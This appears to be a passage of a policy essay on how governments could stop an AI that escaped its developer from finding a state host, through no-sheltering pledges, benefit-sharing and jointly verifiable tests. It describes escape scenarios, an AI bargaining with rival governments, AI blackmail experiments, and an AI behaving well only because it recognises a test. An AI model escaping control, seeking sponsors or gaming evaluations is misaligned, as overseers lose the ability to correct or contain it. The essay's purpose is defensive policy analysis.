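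Sharing AI could also spread the capabilities that make it dangerous. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use in the 1950s, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. To avoid this, the AI Futures Project proposes letting other countries use the best models without giving them the weights, so secret projects can't build on the models and nobody can remove the safeguards.

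This would leave those countries dependent on the supplier, which is why more than a dozen governments in the group's earlier scenario rejected borrowed American compute. A data centre on the country's own soil, under rules that stopped any single supplier from cutting it off, would be more attractive. But if the government expelled the inspectors, it would also be a very good place for an escaped AI to run. *Additional research for Plan A* relays a similar criticism from Tom Davidson, who thinks that building so many data centres adds "dry tinder", the danger Karnofsky saw in idle chips. Sharing medicines, cheap electricity and other products of AI would avoid that danger, but it would do less for a government that wanted military strength.

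### A promise not to shelter

Governments could agree in advance not to shelter an AI that had escaped from another country. Each would promise to report any approach from the AI, refuse it compute and delete any copies it found. If governments believed these promises, each would think its rivals less likely to accept the AI's offer.

Such a promise is easier to make before an escape, while nobody knows which country will lose an AI and which will receive the offer. But governments can guess, because the leading country is more likely to lose a valuable AI and a lagging one has more to gain from taking it in. The leader might therefore have to offer some of the benefits just described in exchange for the promise.

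The UN Security Council has twice imposed comparable duties on all UN members, whether or not they agreed. Resolution 1373, passed seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny safe haven to anyone who finances, plans, supports or commits terrorist acts. Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, forbids states to help non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws against such acquisition, secure dangerous materials and control exports.

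Governments have complied quite well with the requirement to report. All 191 countries then in the UN sent a first report on Resolution 1373, and more than 180 have reported at least once on Resolution 1540. But the reports show what laws a country has passed, not what its intelligence services are doing, and neither resolution's committee can punish anyone.

The record on safe haven is worse. In 2011 American forces found bin Laden living near Pakistan's military academy, though Pakistan denied knowing he was there. In 2022 an American drone killed his successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul, a year after the Taliban returned to power. The Taliban had lost power in 2001 for sheltering bin Laden, but at least some of them were apparently willing to shelter Zawahiri too.

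Financial pressure had more effect. In 2018 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing, put Pakistan on a public list of countries under increased monitoring. Pakistan convicted several militant leaders before the task force removed it from the list in 2022. A no-sheltering agreement would probably need similar pressure, such as automatic limits on chip sales to a country that refused inspection.

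The agreement would also be difficult to word. Resolution 1373 doesn't define terrorism, and some governments have used it to justify repressing their opponents. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor but excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. If diplomats copied that definition, a sponsor could escape the rule by declaring that the AI now worked for the government. The agreement would have to cover any AI that had escaped its original operator's control, whoever had adopted it since. China might object that this would also protect American companies from Chinese spies.

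The great powers could veto enforcement of the agreement. But worried officials could still cite it as law when a minister wanted to accept the AI's offer, and prosecutors could use it against a private company that hosted the AI.

It should also leave room for bargaining. Under Plan A, governments would prepare to trade with an escaped AI rather than treat it as wholly hostile. An AI that could negotiate openly would have less reason to look for a sponsor. But governments would have to negotiate together so that it couldn't play them off against each other.

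### Evidence that a rival can check

None of this will persuade a government that thinks the AI is safe. A warning from a rival it distrusts wouldn't help much either, but experts who run the tests themselves don't have to trust the rival's motives.

The Cold War provides an encouraging precedent. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons, and the two disagreed about how to interpret the seismic signals. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions at the test site. Two years later they ratified the 1974 treaty that set the limit.

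Open-weight models are the easiest place to start with AI, because anyone can download their weights. Anthropic's blackmail tests included one of them, DeepSeek-R1, so Chinese researchers could repeat the experiment on a Chinese model without American help. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for opening up frontier research too, so that both countries could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. In Plan A, researchers also deliberately build misaligned AIs, under tight control, to see what they do. A joint Chinese and American team could do this with a small model that neither government minded sharing.

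Some Chinese and American experts already know each other. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and the two have published reports on AI terminology. Shared terms would help experts from both countries agree on what a test had found.

An AI that escaped from an American company would be harder for the United States and China to test together, because Washington wouldn't want to hand over its secret weights. Chinese experts could instead run their own tests on a copy, using a sealed machine in a third country, and take home only the results. They might suspect that the Americans had trained the copy to misbehave. To address this, the developer could give Beijing a digital fingerprint of the model before any escape, a short code that reveals nothing about the weights but changes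 if anyone alters them. The experts could then check that the copy matched the original.

The AI might recognise the test and behave well to pass it, so a bad result would be much more convincing than a good one, particularly if Chinese experts had designed the test. But the tests would have to be ready in advance, because an AI could make its offer long before two governments that distrust each other had agreed on a laboratory.

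### If one state refuses to join

Verified limits depend most on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about the United States starting alone. He now thinks it should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because China relies so heavily on American progress that an American slowdown would slow China too.

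The coalition could put more pressure on a smaller country that refused. Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls on chips, then use diplomacy and sanctions, and finally consider stronger measures. These measures might well stop a country with no chip industry from training a frontier model, but they would do much less to stop it from running a fugitive AI on chips it already had.

A no-sheltering agreement would lose much of its value if a state with plenty of compute stayed out, since the AI needs only one host. The other governments would still have reason to keep their promises, because each additional host could make the AI more dangerous. Benefit-sharing would still help if some countries stayed out, because each country it satisfies is one fewer that the AI can recruit. Published evidence would be least affected by a state's refusal to take part, because scientists can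 repeat an experiment even if their government has boycotted the talks.

If the state that refused were the United States or China, none of these measures would reliably stop it from empowering its own AI. Restraint would have to come from people inside the country, such as legislators, military officers or the engineers who ran the system, and they would have to believe the evidence themselves.
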